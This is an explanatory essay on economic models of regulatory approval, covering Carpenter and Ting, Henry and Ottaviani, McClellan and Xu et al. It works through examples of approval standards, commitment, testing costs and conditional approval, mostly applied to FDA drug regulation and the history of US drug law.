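This is because costs do not change the mix of firms in a group where the regulator approves some and refuses others at random. Weak firms make up 48% of applications after one success and 16% of those after a failure and a success, because those shares bring average quality to exactly 0.32. Costs change only how often the regulator must approve to keep weak firms indifferent. More approvals mean more Type I errors and fewer Type II errors.

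A higher submission cost always raises the approval rate. A weak firm with one success pays the cost for certain if it submits now, but if it tests again it pays only after a second success. A higher cost therefore makes submitting now less attractive relative to testing again, and the regulator has to approve more often to keep the two options equally attractive. After a failure, the weak firm chooses between testing again and withdrawing. A higher cost makes testing again less attractive, so the approval rate again has to rise.

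Testing costs work differently, because the firm decides whether to pay for a further test. After one success, a higher testing cost makes weak firms more inclined to skip the second test and submit. The regulator discourages them by approving less often, so Type I errors fall. After a failure, no firm can win approval without a second test. A higher testing cost deters weak firms, so the regulator can approve more of those that remain, and Type I errors rise. The next table shows how small changes in the costs affect the share of applications that end in a Type I error.

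| | After one success | After a failure, then a success |
|---|---|---|
| Original costs | 34.8% | 10.3% |
| Submission cost up from 0.15 to 0.16 | 36.1% | 10.9% |
| Testing cost up from 0.002 to 0.003 | 34.7% | 10.7% |

Late errors stop rising when the submission cost reaches 0.239. Just below that cost, the regulator approves nearly every application that follows a failure and a success, and almost 16% of them are Type I errors. At 0.239 the remaining weak firms drop out and that share falls to zero. A small increase in cost can therefore reduce late errors a lot or raise them slightly, depending on the starting cost.

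The 2004 draft also solves a one-test version, which helps explain the reversal. In that version, a weak firm that submits has always paid for the test, so both costs push approvals up. Some weak firms also drop out before testing, about 41% of them with the numbers used here. Allowing a second test removes that early exit and gives successful firms a further test to skip.

Carpenter and Ting turn this into a prediction about firm size. They reason that large, experienced companies can test more cheaply, partly because of their work on similar products. Type I errors should therefore be more common for large firms among products submitted after short testing, and for small firms among those submitted after long testing. Type II refusals should follow the opposite pattern. Looking at FDA approvals, they found better support for the long-testing prediction than for the short-testing one.

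Raising the standard has the more familiar effect of reducing Type I errors. If k rose from 0.32 to 0.33, weak firms could make up only 37% of early applications instead of 48%, and more of the refused products would be good ones. Carpenter and Ting infer that consumer groups worried about dangerous drugs should want higher standards but cheaper applications, while patient groups worried about delay should want the opposite. Few campaigners on either side would expect the advice about application costs. That advice is sound for small changes in the submission cost, but not for a cut that takes it below 0.239 and brings weak firms back in after a failure.

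### How much depends on the assumptions

The two types of firm differ little. A weak firm starts only one success behind a strong one, so two successful tests can make up for its worse start. Bates and colleagues' model, by contrast, allows many levels of quality. More types would probably not remove the random refusals. With a continuous range, each firm could follow a definite rule and submit only if its private estimate was above some cutoff. But the regulator would still have to refuse some applications, because if it promised to approve them all, firms below the cutoff would submit too.

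The assumptions about cost are harder to accept. Carpenter and Ting cap the testing cost so that weak firms always run the first test. In the worked example the cap is 0.0038, about 1% of what a strong product with one success is worth, whereas Tetenov estimated that an average late-stage drug trial costs around 15% of the prize. The cap is stricter than necessary, but if a test cost more than about 0.008, some weak firms would give up before testing, as they do in the one-test version. The model's most distinctive results therefore apply where tests are cheap.

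Applications, on the other hand, have to be expensive. When the average product with one success falls short of the standard, the early equilibrium in this example requires a submission cost of at least 0.093, roughly a quarter of what a strong product with one success is worth. Carpenter and Ting acknowledge that drug trials cost far more than applications. In 2004 the FDA's fee for an application with clinical data was $573,500. Sales lost to delay could make up much of the difference. They cite a 1992 FDA estimate that a company may earn an average of $10 million for each extra month a drug is on the market, so a year's review would cost $120 million in lost sales. On a scale where 1 is $1 billion, that is 0.12, which is enough for early submission, but the cost of trials would still be far above the cap.

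The regulator must also know these costs, since they determine how often it refuses. Suppose it believes that submission costs 0.15 when the true figure is 0.10. At a refusal rate of 27.4%, a weak firm with one success expects 0.098 from submitting and 0.062 from testing again. All 140 such firms submit, and the average quality of early applications drops to 0.308, below the standard. A regulator that saw enough applications might notice and become stricter, but the model has only one firm and one decision.

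Governments can also change testing costs deliberately. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (2026) models a regulator that pays part of the cost of a developer's staged trial, and tests the idea in simulations based on antibiotic development. In Carpenter and Ting's game, a subsidy that halved the testing cost to 0.001 would raise approvals after one success from 72.6% to 73.0%, and lower them after a failure and a success from 64.4% to 62.2%. Type I errors would rise in the first case and fall in the second.

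The assumption that tests are public matters more to the results. The regulator treats a single success differently from a success that follows a failure, which it can do only if it sees the failure. Suppose every firm that failed its first test hid the failure, tested again and reported the second result only if it was a success. Then 389 of the 1,000 firms could show a single success, instead of 230, and the average quality in that group would fall from 0.308 to 0.297. Carpenter and colleagues kept the assumption of public tests in their 2009 model. McClellan (2022) says in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms* that it is reasonable for drugs if the regulator can make companies register trials in advance and can verify the results.

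Regulators can respond to hidden testing by becoming more sceptical, so it does not necessarily make them easier to fool. Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, gives the example of a professor seeking a pay rise from a dean. The dean thinks there is a 20% chance that the professor's research is good. She will give a small rise if her estimate reaches 40% and a large one if it reaches 80%. If she can see every test, the professor picks a lenient one that good research always passes and bad research passes three times in eight. A pass raises the dean's estimate to exactly 40%.

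If testing is private, the dean can no longer trust that pass, because the professor could have secretly run a second, conclusive test and hidden a bad result. To be believed, the professor has to start with a much tougher test, which bad research passes only one time in 16. A pass then raises the dean's belief to 80%. The professor passes a quarter of the time instead of half, and the dean learns more. But Lou's professor can design any test at no cost and can hide later results but not earlier ones, which differs from the situation of a company with expensive trials and many undisclosed past failures.

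*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) compares hidden and observable testing when the decision maker has a higher safety standard than the firm-like agent. The agent can exploit secrecy only if the decision maker is already fairly inclined to keep the product on the market. In some cases, both sides do better when testing is hidden. An earlier version (Herresthal, 2020) suggests this is because the agent may stop testing for strategic reasons when every result is visible, even though more tests could benefit both sides.

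A regulator that wants full disclosure can also demand more evidence. In *When to Request Evidence?* (2026), the decision maker can order its own tests after hearing the agent's report. If it wants to keep its final decisions efficient, the cheapest way to get the agent to disclose everything is to test more than in the baseline scheme, including in some cases where a report would otherwise have been enough. Carpenter and Ting's regulator cannot order a test or ask for another one, and they list this power among the features of real approval that their model leaves out.

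The early equilibrium also depends on the firm's profit rising with quality. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, describe Carpenter and Ting's firm as signalling its quality through when it submits. In Henry and Ottaviani's own model, the firm earns the same fixed benefit from approval whether the product is good or bad. If Carpenter and Ting's firms also earned a fixed benefit, strong and weak firms would gain equally from submitting after one success. But a strong firm would gain more from testing again, because it is more likely to succeed in a second test. At any refusal rate that left weak firms indifferent, strong firms would therefore rather test again.

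Early applications would then come only from weak firms, and the regulator would refuse them. Unless the average product with one success was already good enough to approve, only the late equilibrium would remain, and the prediction that large firms' quick applications contain more Type I errors would no longer hold. That prediction is therefore most plausible where buyers can soon tell how well a product works, so that bad products sell worse than good ones.

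## What changes when the regulator can commit to a standard

Carpenter and Ting's regulator decides each application on its merits, while Tetenov's announces a rule and keeps to it. The two models differ in so many other ways that we can learn little about the effect of commitment by comparing them. Henry and Ottaviani isolate it by keeping the firm, the product and the research the same and varying only what each side can commit to.

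In the model, a product is either good or bad. The firm and the regulator start with the same belief about whether it is good, so neither has private information and no sorting happens before the first test. The firm can pay for research, which continuously produces public results that each move the shared belief slightly up or down. If the regulator approves, the firm earns the prize, R, whether or not the product is good. The regulator gains from approving a good product, loses from approving a bad one, and pays nothing for the research.

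The firm chooses the abandonment point (the belief at which it gives up), and the regulator sets the approval standard. Research continues while the belief lies between the two.

### One person making both decisions

The benchmark is a 1945 model by the statistician Abraham Wald, in which one person both pays for evidence and makes the final decision. More evidence helps only if it might change the decision, and gathering it takes money and time. In Wald's solution, the decision-maker approves once their estimated probability that approval is right rises to an upper cutoff, rejects once it falls to a lower one, and keeps researching in between. If research is free and delay does no harm, the cutoffs are 1 and 0, so research continues until the answer is certain. As research becomes more expensive, the cutoffs move closer together.

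Henry and Ottaviani first consider a single decision maker who controls both research and approval and counts the gains and losses of both firm and regulator, including the cost of research. They then divide the role between the firm, which pays for research and can stop it, and the regulator, which decides on approval.

### When the firm makes a single request

Suppose the regulator gains 1 from approving a good product and loses 4 from approving a bad one. If it had to decide at once, with a belief q that the product is good, it would be indifferent when:

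q × 1 − (1 − q) × 4 = 0

This gives q = 0.8, the myopic cutoff. Above it, approving is better than refusing, and below it, refusing is better.

In the first regime, the firm can ask for approval only once, and the regulator must then approve or reject. The regulator approves at any belief of 0.8 or more. The firm therefore stops researching and applies as soon as the belief reaches 0.8, since further research could only put its approval at risk.

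Suppose the belief starts at 0.4 and research is free. The firm never gives up early, so the belief ends at either 0.8 or 0. Under Bayes' rule, the average of the possible later beliefs must equal the present one. The firm therefore reaches 0.8 half the time, since half of 0.8 is 0.4. Of 100 such products, 40 are good and 60 are bad. The regulator approves 50, all 40 good ones and 10 bad ones, so one bad product in six gets through.

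The regulator gains 40 from the good products and loses 40 on the bad ones, so it does no better than if it had refused everything, even though it now has much better information. All the benefit of the research goes to the firm, which wins approval for 50 products instead of none.

This is also the best the firm could do if it could design any test it liked and had to report the result honestly. Kamenica and Gentzkow solved that problem in 2011 in their theory of Bayesian persuasion, which covers how to choose what evidence to produce when trying to influence someone else's decision. The firm's ideal test here would pass every good product and one bad product in six. Lou's professor chose the same kind of test when the dean could see every result. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that whoever chooses the test commits to it in advance. Henry and Ottaviani show that the firm doesn't need to, because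 it never wants to change its plan of researching until the belief reaches the cutoff.

Because research is costly, the firm gives up on some products. Suppose the firm's prize is 1, in the same units as the regulator's gains and losses, research costs 0.10 a year, and both sides discount the future at 11% a year. A typical year of research multiplies the odds that a product is good by about 2.7 if it is good, and divides them by the same amount if it is bad. The firm then abandons a product when the belief that it is good falls to 0.095. Research lasts about 1.3 years on average and costs 13% of the prize, which is close to Tetenov's figure for late-stage drug trials.

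### When the regulator can always ask for more

In the second regime, the regulator can respond to an application by waiting for more evidence. The firm must then either continue the research or abandon the product.

The regulator will no longer approve at 0.8. At that belief it expects to gain nothing from approval, so it loses nothing by waiting, and more research, which the firm pays for, might show that the product is bad. The only drawback for the regulator is that patients wait longer for a good product. As the belief rises, this drawback grows and further evidence becomes less valuable, until approving becomes the better choice, at 0.977 in the example.

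The firm responds by giving up sooner. At any given belief, a higher standard means a smaller chance of approval and more research to pay for. A firm that was just willing to continue when the standard was 0.8 will stop when it is 0.977. The belief at which the firm abandons research doubles, from 0.095 to 0.19.

The regulator would prefer the firm to continue its research after bad results, because this costs the regulator nothing and sometimes keeps a good product from being abandoned. But demanding more evidence makes the firm more likely to give up. If delay did the regulator no harm, no amount of evidence would satisfy it, and a firm that had to pay for research would never start.

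This result relies on the firm being unable to pause. In the model, a firm that stops researching after the regulator asks for more must abandon the product. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020) points out that this rule lets the regulator force the firm to continue. If the firm could stop at a belief of 0.85 and wait, a regulator that expected no more evidence would rather approve than wait too. A drug company whose patent is running out can't wait for long, but a firm whose product already earns money elsewhere might be able to.

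### Why a committed regulator sets a lower standard

In the third regime, the regulator announces a standard before research begins and must approve any product that meets it. The regulator commits to a more lenient standard than it would apply without commitment.

At 0.977, the uncommitted regulator has balanced the value of more evidence against the harm from delay, so it loses almost nothing by lowering the standard slightly. With a lower standard, the firm is also more willing to continue after bad results, which is a real gain for the regulator. The regulator should keep lowering the standard until a further reduction would lose more from approving on weaker evidence than it would gain from the firm continuing. In the example, that point is 0.958, and the firm's abandonment point falls from 0.19 to 0.16.

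The firm gains too, because approval is easier to reach. Henry and Ottaviani prove that commitment never leaves either side worse off than when the regulator can always ask for more evidence. The table compares the regimes for 100 products, each with a starting belief of 0.4. Gains are in units of the prize, after research costs and discounting.

| | Approval standard | Abandonment point | Bad products approved | Good products abandoned | Regulator's gain | Firm's gain |
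|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single request | 0.80 | 0.095 | 8.7 | 5.4 | 0 | 26 |
| Can ask for more | 0.977 | 0.19 | 0.6 | 14.0 | 17 | 6 |
| Committed standard | 0.958 | 0.16 | 1.3 | 11.4 | 18 | 9 |

When a product reaches 0.958, the regulator will be tempted to break its promise and ask for more, because the firm has already paid for the research. If firms expected this, they would give up as early as they do without commitment, and both sides would lose the benefit.

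Henry and Ottaviani's regulator promises to approve products that it would prefer to test further, while Tetenov's promises to refuse products that fail its standard. Political pressure to approve AI models would make Tetenov's promise harder to keep. An agency could be good at keeping one of these promises but not the other.

The best standard to commit to also depends on how good the product looks at the start. If the starting belief is low, the firm is close to giving up, so encouragement matters more and the regulator should set a lower standard. If the belief is already high, the firm is likely to succeed anyway, and leniency mostly means approving on weaker evidence. The regulator should therefore set its lowest standards, though never below the myopic cutoff, for the products it doubts most, which would be awkward to defend in public. Henry and Ottaviani consider only standards that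 stay fixed during research, but McClellan finds that the best rule lowers the standard as research goes on.

### When leaving authority with the firm is better

When research is free and nobody minds waiting, commitment is clearly best. The regulator can demand certainty, so it approves all 40 good products and no bad ones. The regulator and the firm gain 40 each, for a total of 80. Under a single request, the total is 50, and the firm gets all of it.

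Research costs and delay can reverse this ranking. Henry and Ottaviani prove that, for any discount rate, if research costs are high enough, a single request produces a higher total than a committed standard. The next table gives the totals for the same 100 products at three levels of research cost, with the discount rate still at 11%.

| Research cost per year | Wald's decision-maker | Single request | Can ask for more | Committed standard |
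|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 53 | 42 | 51 | 51 |
| 0.10 | 31 | 26 | 23 | 27 |
| 0.24 | 15 | 13 | 0 | 12 |

At a cost of 0.24, a regulator that can always ask for more gets no research, because the firm starts with a belief of 0.4 and would give up at any belief below about 0.47. If the regulator instead commits to a lower standard of 0.90, the firm does some research and continues until the belief falls to 0.28. But if the firm needs to reach only 0.80, it continues until the belief falls to 0.20, and the total is slightly higher.

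Part of the reason is that firms always give up too early. They care only about winning approval, not about the evidence's value to the regulator, so even under a single request they abandon more good products than Wald's decision-maker would. A higher standard makes this worse. The regulator also ignores the firm's profit and the cost of research, so it asks for more evidence than is worth paying for. At a cost of 0.24, Wald's decision-maker would approve at 0.86, below even the committed regulator's 0.90.

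Delay alone can have the same effect. When research is free, the single request produces the higher total in this example once the discount rate exceeds about 30% a year. The result depends on how fast evidence arrives compared with how fast its value declines, so a rate of 11% would be enough if research were a little over a third as fast.

The reversal gives only limited support for deregulation. Under a single request, the firm still has to produce public evidence, and someone still refuses products that fall short of 0.8. The reversal also depends on the regulator waiting until the firm applies. *Keeping the Listener Engaged* notes that if the regulator could decide at any moment, and lost anything by waiting, it would decide at once. The firm's research leaves the regulator no better off on average, so it would have no reason to wait. The 13 and 12 in the last row are also close enough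 that small changes in the assumptions can reverse their order.

### Whose gains the total includes

The total is the firm's gain plus the regulator's. In the application to drugs, the regulator's gains and losses are those of patients, so the total covers only companies and patients and excludes harm to third parties.

Harm to people whom neither the regulator nor the firm takes into account can reverse the result. At a research cost of 0.24, a single request leads to 6.6 bad approvals per 100 products and a committed standard leads to 2.0. The committed standard would be ahead again if each bad approval also did outsiders about 0.3 of harm, which is small compared with the 4 that the regulator already loses from it. If good products had large benefits for outsiders, as a vaccine does, the single request would gain instead, because it abandons fewer good products.

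*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) models a regulator that counts everyone's gains and losses, controls approval and withdrawal, and can keep learning about a product after launch. The firm earns the same whether its product is good or bad, so without regulation it would launch immediately and never withdraw. When good products bring others little benefit, firms research too eagerly because they do not bear the harm from bad products. The regulator should then set tougher standards than it would if it controlled the research itself or, better, make firms pay for harm. When the benefits to others are large, firms research too little and the regulator should be more lenient.

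A regulator that counts the firm's profit would also behave differently in the original model. Suppose the prize of 1 in the example is a price that patients pay. Before paying it, patients gain 2 from a good product and lose 3 from a bad one. A regulator that adds up everyone's gains ignores the payment, so its myopic cutoff is 0.6. Under a single request, the firm would research until the belief reached 0.6, where approval is worth nothing to society on average, so the research spending would be wasted. Society does better if patients or their doctors decide, because the price raises their cutoff to 0.8. Henry and Ottaviani find that when such a regulator cannot commit, it can gain by handing the decision to someone stricter.

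A regulator that can commit to a standard should keep the approval decision for itself. It may promise a higher standard than the one it would apply if it couldn't commit, which a regulator that cared only about patients would never do. This happens when the price is high enough to make firms research products with poor prospects. For the least promising products, the regulator should set a standard so high that firms never start research. Henry and Ottaviani compare this with the FDA's power to stop a company from beginning human trials. In 2013, the agency put 8.9% of 1,410 applications to begin trials on hold, and later allowed about half of those to proceed.

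The timing of the price also matters. Henry and Ottaviani assume that the price is fixed before research begins. If the firm could set it when it applied, it could charge patients everything the product was worth to them. It would then bear all the costs and collect all the benefits, like Wald's decision-maker, and all three regimes would give the same result. If the patients' side set the price then, it would offer nothing, and a firm that foresaw this would do no research.

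### Promising not to reopen a decision

A regulator may also need to promise what it will do after approval. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) studies activities whose effects become clear only once they are under way. The regulator can reverse its approval later, but the firm must then pay to undo what it has done.

Suppose an activity runs for one year before anyone learns its effects and could then run for four more. The firm earns 1 a year from it. Counting that profit, society is equally likely to gain 3 a year or lose 2. Undoing the activity would cost the firm 7. If the activity proves harmful, the regulator will order the firm to undo it, because society would lose 8 over the next four years, which is more than 7. The firm expects to earn 1 in the first year and 2 on average afterwards, but also to pay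 3.5 on average for a reversal. It would lose 0.5 on average, so it does not go ahead. If the regulator promised never to reopen the case, the firm would go ahead and society would gain 2.5 on average, even though the activity would continue if it proved harmful.

When an activity is easy to reverse, the regulator may instead do well to allow it even if it expects the activity to be harmful on average, because it can learn whether the harm is real and then stop it. That gives firms a reason to make reversal harder. Ottaviani and Wickelgren suggest Facebook's integration of WhatsApp with its other services as an example, since it would make a break-up harder.

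### The three regimes in US drug law

Henry and Ottaviani match their regimes to three stages in the history of US drug regulation. The match is helpful but looser than one might expect from the model.

They associate the single request with the years after 1905, when the American Medical Association set up a council to evaluate drugs. Companies paid a fee, and the council checked a drug's ingredients and safety. A drug that passed could carry the association's seal and be advertised in its journal. The council could withhold its endorsement but could not demand more research, and doctors and patients decided whether to use the drug. The Pure Food and Drugs Act of 1906 added federal penalties for adulterated and mislabelled medicines but did not require review before sale.

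In the model, everyone can trust the evidence, but buyers in this period often could not. Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* describes Banbar, a supposed diabetes cure made from milk sugar and horsetail, which some patients took instead of insulin. When the FDA sued in the 1930s, the maker produced letters from grateful customers, and officials matched a sample of them with the customers' death certificates. The maker still won, because the law banned false claims only if the seller intended to defraud. The model's single request regime, with its honest public research, is therefore much better than what Americans had in 1906.

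The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 corresponds to the case where the regulator can always ask for more evidence. Companies had to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, and the FDA could block the drug or delay it by requiring more data. The best-known case is thalidomide, a sedative whose American licensee applied for approval in September 1960. According to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*, the medical officer Frances Kelsey refused to approve it because there was too little clinical evidence, despite intense pressure from the company. By the autumn of 1961, foreign health officials had linked the drug to severe birth defects, and thousands of cases were eventually found worldwide.

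But under the 1938 law, an application took effect automatically after 60 days, a period the FDA could extend to 180, unless the agency intervened. The FDA therefore had to object in time and could not simply wait, as the regulator in the model can. Some Americans also received thalidomide without its being approved, because the company distributed it to nearly 20,000 patients while the application was pending.

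The 1962 amendments, which followed the thalidomide disaster, correspond to commitment. They required companies to get FDA approval before selling a drug and to provide substantial evidence of effectiveness from well-controlled trials. Henry and Ottaviani interpret the agency's new authority to set standards for each stage of testing as the power to commit to a standard before research starts. This is the weakest part of the match, because an agency that can set a standard can also change it or ask for more evidence after seeing the results, and the theory requires companies to believe that it won't.

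The amendments also changed what companies had to prove, so comparing drugs from before and after 1962 can't isolate the effect of commitment. In the model, a regulator that can always ask for more evidence approves the fewest bad products. Yet when the FDA reviewed the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it found that about a third were ineffective, probably because the 1938 law required proof of safety and generally left doctors to judge effectiveness.

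## Approval standards that change as evidence arrives

Henry and Ottaviani's committed regulator announces one standard and keeps it throughout the research. McClellan lets the regulator commit to any rule, including one where the standard depends on all the results so far. He finds that a fixed standard is best only if the firm must see the research through once it has started. When the firm can quit at any time, the regulator does better with a standard that falls as bad results accumulate.

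### Lowering the standard as the firm is about to quit

In Henry and Ottaviani's example of 100 products, the regulator gains 1 from approving a good product and loses 4 from approving a bad one. The best fixed standard is to approve a product when the estimated probability that it is good reaches 0.958. Firms give up when that probability falls to 0.16. They abandon about 70 of the 100 products, including 11 good ones.

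McClellan compares two mechanisms. Under the first, the regulator keeps the standard fixed and loses those 70 products. Under the second, it waits until the firm is about to quit and then lowers the standard once, say to 0.90. The firm is then willing to continue until the belief falls to about 0.125. Between three and four of the 70 products recover and win approval, and nine in ten of these are good. Before discounting, the regulator gains about 3.1 from the good ones and loses 1.4 on the bad ones, compared with nothing from the 70 products under the first mechanism. The 30 products that reach 0.958 without first falling to 0.16 face the same standard as before.

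The regulator gives up less by making this concession late. If it started at 0.90, it would also approve its most promising products on weaker evidence. By waiting, it relaxes the standard only for products it would otherwise lose.

The same reasoning applies when the firm is about to quit at 0.125, and again after that. Under the optimal rule, the standard stays at its opening level until the firm wants to quit. It then falls continuously instead of in steps, dropping with each new low in the belief by just enough to keep the firm from quitting. Eventually a further cut would do the regulator more harm than good, and the regulator rejects the product. In the example, this happens when the standard reaches the myopic cutoff of 0.8.

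If the belief recovers, the standard stays where it is, so it depends only on the lowest belief so far. A product at a belief of 0.12 can win approval only if the belief rises again, so the firm cares about the standard it will face then. If the standard rose along with the belief, lowering it would not encourage the firm to continue. The regulator could lower the standard further now and raise it later, but McClellan proves that the regulator does best by holding it steady for as long as it can.

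| Lowest belief so far | Approval standard | Share of products approved at this standard that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 or higher | 0.977 | 2% |
| 0.16 | 0.955 | 4% |
| 0.14 | 0.929 | 7% |
| 0.12 | 0.886 | 11% |
| 0.10 | 0.821 | 18% |
| 0.095 | 0.80 | 20% |

The opening standard is higher than the best fixed one, because the regulator no longer has to be lenient with every product to keep firms from abandoning the struggling ones. Over the 100 products, the regulator approves 1.3 bad ones, as with the fixed standard, but firms abandon 6 good ones instead of 11. The regulator's gain rises from 18 to 20. The firms' gain falls from 9 to 6, since they face a stricter standard at first and each later concession is just enough to keep them from quitting. The combined gain of the regulator and the firms hardly changes.

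McClellan's rule also uses the same schedule of standards for every product, whereas Henry and Ottaviani's best fixed standard depends on how good the product looks at the start. Under McClellan's rule, a product with a starting belief of 0.12 enters the schedule partway down, at a standard of 0.886.

### Why late approvals contain more errors

In the example, about 27 products are approved at the opening standard, and 2% of them are bad. Another 9 are approved later, and 8% of those are bad. Under a fixed standard, the share of approved products that are bad would be the same however long the research took. A high error rate among slow approvals would not prove that a regulator had been careless, since the best possible rule produces the same pattern.

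In Carpenter and Ting's worked example, by contrast, the quick applications led to more Type I errors, because weak firms with one lucky success submitted alongside strong ones. This can't happen in McClellan's model because the firm has no private information at this stage.

No drug agency publishes a sliding scale of this kind, but McClellan thinks repeat trials have a similar effect. If an agency judges a second trial by the same standard as the first, it has in effect lowered its overall standard after the failure, because a drug that fails once and then passes has less evidence in its favour than one that passes at the first attempt. He also cites the FDA's 2018 proposal to drop one of its criteria for success in Alzheimer's trials, after a long run of failures had discouraged companies from investing. He acknowledges that this example fits less closely, because the failures involved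 many different drugs.

McClellan shows that a regulator can reach the same outcome in equilibrium without committing to the rule, as long as the firm has no private information. This holds even though the regulator will be tempted to raise the standard once the evidence for a product recovers.

### A fast track for confident firms

McClellan then supposes that the firm starts out either confident or doubtful about its product because it knows something the regulator doesn't. In this version, the standard is an amount of evidence. The regulator would like to require less evidence from a confident firm, because fewer good results are needed to reach the same belief about its product. But then a doubtful firm would claim to be confident, and the regulator cannot fine it for lying.

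The regulator can instead offer a fast track. A firm that claims to be confident faces a low standard at first, but if its early results are poor enough, the standard jumps above its initial level.

Suppose good products have poor early results 20% of the time and bad products 70% of the time. A confident firm thinks its product has a 60% chance of being good, so it expects to fall off the track with probability 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 40%. A doubtful firm that puts the chance at 30% expects to fall off 55% of the time. If staying on the track is worth an extra $100 million compared with the ordinary route, and falling off costs $100 million, the two firms expect:

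- confident firm: 0.60 × 100 − 0.40 × 100 = +$20 million
- doubtful firm: 0.45 × 100 − 0.55 × 100 = −$10 million

Only firms that are confident in their products take the fast track, although all firms face the same terms and those terms involve no payments. The penalty deters firms with doubtful products because they think the results that trigger it are more likely than confident firms do.

When a product's results fall off, the regulator can raise the standard just far enough that a doubtful firm would quit at once, instead of rejecting the product. Rejection would punish a lying firm no more than the higher standard does, and it would end the research of confident firms that had been unlucky. If the results get worse still, the regulator can gradually lower the standard again without tempting doubtful firms, and the rule eventually becomes the ordinary falling one.

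McClellan proves this when there are two types of firm, the regulator bears none of the research cost, and the confident firm is optimistic enough. For some parameter values, the confident firm faces a higher standard throughout instead of getting a fast track, because the doubtful firm needs more encouragement to do any research. Commitment also matters more than before, since the regulator may have to promise doubtful firms approval below the myopic cutoff so that they report honestly.

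The menu fails if the regulator never removes anyone from the fast track. In the example, the doubtful firm would then gain the full $100 million by overstating its confidence. The FDA's fast-track and accelerated approval programmes both allow it to remove a drug after disappointing trials, which McClellan sees as a sign that they fit his model. But the menu separates firms only if companies expect the agency to use that power. The menu also fails if firms can hide poor early results.

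Higher testing costs can help the regulator when the firm has private information about its product, because a firm with doubts must then pay more to pursue a claim it doesn't believe. Otherwise, higher costs only hurt the regulator, because firms quit sooner. McClellan takes this as a reason to make drug companies pay for their own trials. He also proves that a regulator does better facing a firm that knows for certain whether its product is good than one that knows only what the regulator knows. Under the same approval rule, an informed firm with a bad product quits earlier than an uninformed one.

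### Combining approval with withdrawal and liability

McClellan's game ends at approval. Henry and colleagues add a second phase, in which evidence keeps arriving while the product is on sale, and the firm or the regulator can withdraw the product. They compare three ways to control a firm that would otherwise launch immediately and never withdraw. Under liability, the firm pays a charge for as long as a bad product is on sale. Under withdrawal regulation, the regulator orders the product off the market once the belief that it is good falls to a set point. Under authorisation, the regulator controls both approval and withdrawal. In all three cases, the firm decides when to abandon its research before launch.

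If a firm collects the full benefit of a good product and is liable for all the harm from a bad one, its gains and losses match society's, so it makes every decision correctly. But suppose a good product is worth 10 a year to society and earns the firm only 6, while a bad one costs society 4 a year after counting the firm's profit. Under full liability, the firm also loses 4 a year on a bad product. Ignoring the value of further learning, the firm would withdraw the product whenever the probability that the product is good is below 0.4, although society would want to keep it on sale down to a probability of 0.29.

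A smaller charge that leaves the firm with −2.4 from a bad product would make it withdraw at the right point, because both of its payoffs would then be 60% of society's. But the firm would still pay the whole cost of research while bearing only 60% of society's gains and losses, so it would give up on doubtful products too soon and launch promising ones on too little evidence. No single charge can correct the research, launch and withdrawal decisions together.

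If the regulator orders withdrawal at the same point, the firm continues researching for longer than it would under liability. It keeps its profits until the order comes, even if the product is bad, so the product is worth more to it. The firm also has a reason to build up evidence before launch, since a product that only just qualifies could soon be withdrawn.

The best combination of approval standards, withdrawal standards and liability depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the firm. When that share is small, the regulator should set the approval and withdrawal standards it would choose if it controlled everything, and use liability only to discourage excess research. As that share grows, liability should shrink. Once firms do too little research even with no liability, the regulator should protect approved products from lawsuits and make both standards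 more lenient.

In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that FDA approval protects a medical device's maker from lawsuits under state law, but in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) it held that approval does not protect a drug's maker. The model would support this difference only if good devices benefited outsiders more than good drugs do, which is doubtful.

The model leaves out factors that could change the result. In the model, the firm can always pay what it owes, and its revenue doesn't fall when buyers learn that the product is bad. The regulator aims only at social welfare, though Henry and colleagues acknowledge that industries can capture specialised agencies. They add that public subsidies for research would weaken the case for lenient standards.

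### Selling a drug while the last trial runs

Many regulators allow a company to sell a drug on preliminary evidence while it runs a larger confirmatory trial. Xu, Lopomo and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals*, ask when this is worth doing. In their model, only the company knows what the confirmatory trial will cost. The company and the regulator have the same beliefs about how well the drug works, and the trial will reveal the truth.

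The regulator cannot pay the company, but it can make the trial more attractive in two ways. It can grant conditional approval for part of the market, which brings in revenue during the trial and raises later sales as doctors get to know the drug. It can also promise a more lenient final standard than the one it would want to apply after seeing the results.

Suppose selling to the whole market during the trial would earn the company $100 million. Final approval would earn it $300 million more, plus up to another $100 million in proportion to its early sales. The drug has a 20% chance of meeting the regulator's usual standard, and the trial costs $100 million. Without help, the company expects to earn 20% of $300 million, or $60 million, so it won't run the trial. The regulator can change this in either of two ways:

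- Conditional approval for a third of the market brings in $33 million now and raises expected later revenue to $67 million.
- A more lenient final standard, which the drug has a 33% chance of meeting, raises expected later revenue to $100 million.

Conditional approval and leniency each give the firm just enough to cover the cost of the trial. Conditional approval exposes a third of patients to a drug that probably doesn't work, but only until the trial ends. Leniency may leave a weak drug on the market permanently.

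If the regulator is confident that trials are cheap, it should offer no leniency and should grant conditional approval only when early access is worthwhile in its own right. If trials may be expensive, the best policy is a single take-it-or-leave-it offer that combines some conditional approval with a final standard. Companies with low enough costs accept it. Xu and colleagues prove this for drugs whose price never falls. For drugs whose price later drops to cost, their policy achieves at least 97.5% of the best possible result with realistic numbers.

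In the calibration, the regulator makes no offer for the least promising drugs. For slightly better ones, it offers leniency on the final evidence but doesn't allow early sales. As prospects improve further, it shifts from leniency towards conditional approval, and the most promising drugs get full conditional approval and no leniency. The regulator is therefore most lenient towards drugs that look weak but might turn out well.

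The lenient standard can fall below the point where a drug is worth its price. Henry and Ottaviani's regulator would never set a standard that low, because in their model a firm stops its research as soon as it reaches the standard. Every approved product therefore only just meets the standard, and a standard below that point would mean a loss on each one. In Xu and colleagues' model, one trial reveals exactly how good the drug is, and drugs that far exceed the standard can make up for those that barely pass.

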